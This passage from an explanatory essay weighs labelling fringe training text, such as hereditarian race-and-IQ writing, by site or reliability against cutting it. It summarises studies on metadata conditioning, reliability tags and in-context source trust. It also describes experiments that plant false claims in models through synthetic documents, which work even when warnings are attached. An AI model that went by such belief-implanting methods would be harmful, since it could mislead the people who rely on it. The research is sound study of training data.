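In the earlier example, 62% of the text on the subject is hereditarian, and a model that matched this frequency would give hereditarian answers to 62% of unlabelled prompts. The figure would be 20% with a mainstream label in the prompt and 90% with a fringe label, matching the hereditarian share of each kind of text. Unlike reweighting, labelling leaves the proportions of fringe and mainstream text unchanged, so labelled training alone might not change the answers to unlabelled prompts. The developer would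 have to add the mainstream label to each prompt or use post-training to make the model answer by default as if the label were there. Gao and colleagues did not study how labels interact with post-training.

Labelling fringe text has an important advantage over cutting or removing it, because the model still trains on all of it. The model can learn what advocates argue, which slogans they use, where their figures come from and which outlets publish them. A student who asks what a fringe newsletter claims could then get an accurate answer, along with replies to those claims. Site labels also don't need a classifier, so they avoid the classification errors that weighting would multiply. However, they record only where a copy appeared, so a journal article reposted by American Renaissance would have that site's label.

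The labels' level of detail seems to matter. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that web addresses sped up training while quality scores and topic labels did not. But *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores helped about as much as addresses. With either one, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Coarse scores made no noticeable difference, and marking every document as "fringe" or "mainstream" would be very coarse. However, these studies measured how fast a model improves on general tests, and even a coarse label might help it keep two kinds of source apart.

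Gao and colleagues also found that labelling only the most common websites was less effective than labelling all of them. This is relevant because much fringe writing about race and IQ may be on small sites.

### Whether models learn which sources to trust

When Gao and colleagues replaced each website's name with a random string, MeCo's average score was still 56.7%, so its success doesn't prove that models learn which sources are reliable. The labels helped by showing which documents belonged together. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether the model had learned to give more weight to useful groups or had only organised the text better.

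Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested reliability more directly. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements about who each alias was, along with questions and answers about the same aliases. Statements that began with one random tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with a second tag never did. They then trained the model on new statements without questions, and it made more use of those with the reliable tag.

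The effect was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. It disappeared when the person's name came before the alias. In one direct test, statements with a completely new tag did better than those with the reliable tag, which is puzzling.

Signs of authority within a document seem to matter less. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their synthetic documents to attribute the false claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular, with no clear effect on how well the models absorbed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language somewhat reduced absorption on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. These findings are compatible with the alias experiment because the tag there perfectly predicted which statements would agree with other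 text, whereas the mention of a famous university in an article does not.

Explicit warnings can also fail. The news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* describes models trained on documents that repeatedly denied a false claim they contained, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal in the 100 metres. The models tended to treat the claim as true, even when the documents came with a warning that their source was unreliable. Corrections that gave the true fact, such as the name of the real winner, worked only partly, and the models still accepted the six false claims 39.9% of the time on average.

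If the same happens in pretraining, putting the word "unreliable" in front of a fringe article might do little good, and a rebuttal that repeatedly states the hereditarian claim could teach it to the model. In that case, critics would do better to state directly what the evidence supports. But the effect may be specific to experiments that train a finished model on a narrow set of documents. A discussion of the research, *Negation Neglect*, raises the question of whether it occurs elsewhere, since models also train on novels full of false statements.

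Labels can also help when a chatbot reads web pages, though again only partly. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models favoured more reputable sources when texts in the prompt disagreed. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarise a text from the news agency Reuters and another from an unknown source, and ignore the unreliable one. The unreliable text still influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 29% by GPT-4o and 24% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better, but a warning label on a fringe page shouldn't be the only safeguard.

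Reliability labels also require somebody to rate the sources. The comparison of news sites' crawler rules used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes as contested and centred on English-language outlets. A single rating can hide differences within an outlet. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites a benchmark, Learn2Discern, whose developers acknowledge that a source's credibility can depend on the claim. A journal article might report test scores accurately but draw a poor inference about their cause. Website addresses are a better starting point for labels because people who disagree about whether to trust a text can still agree on where it appeared.
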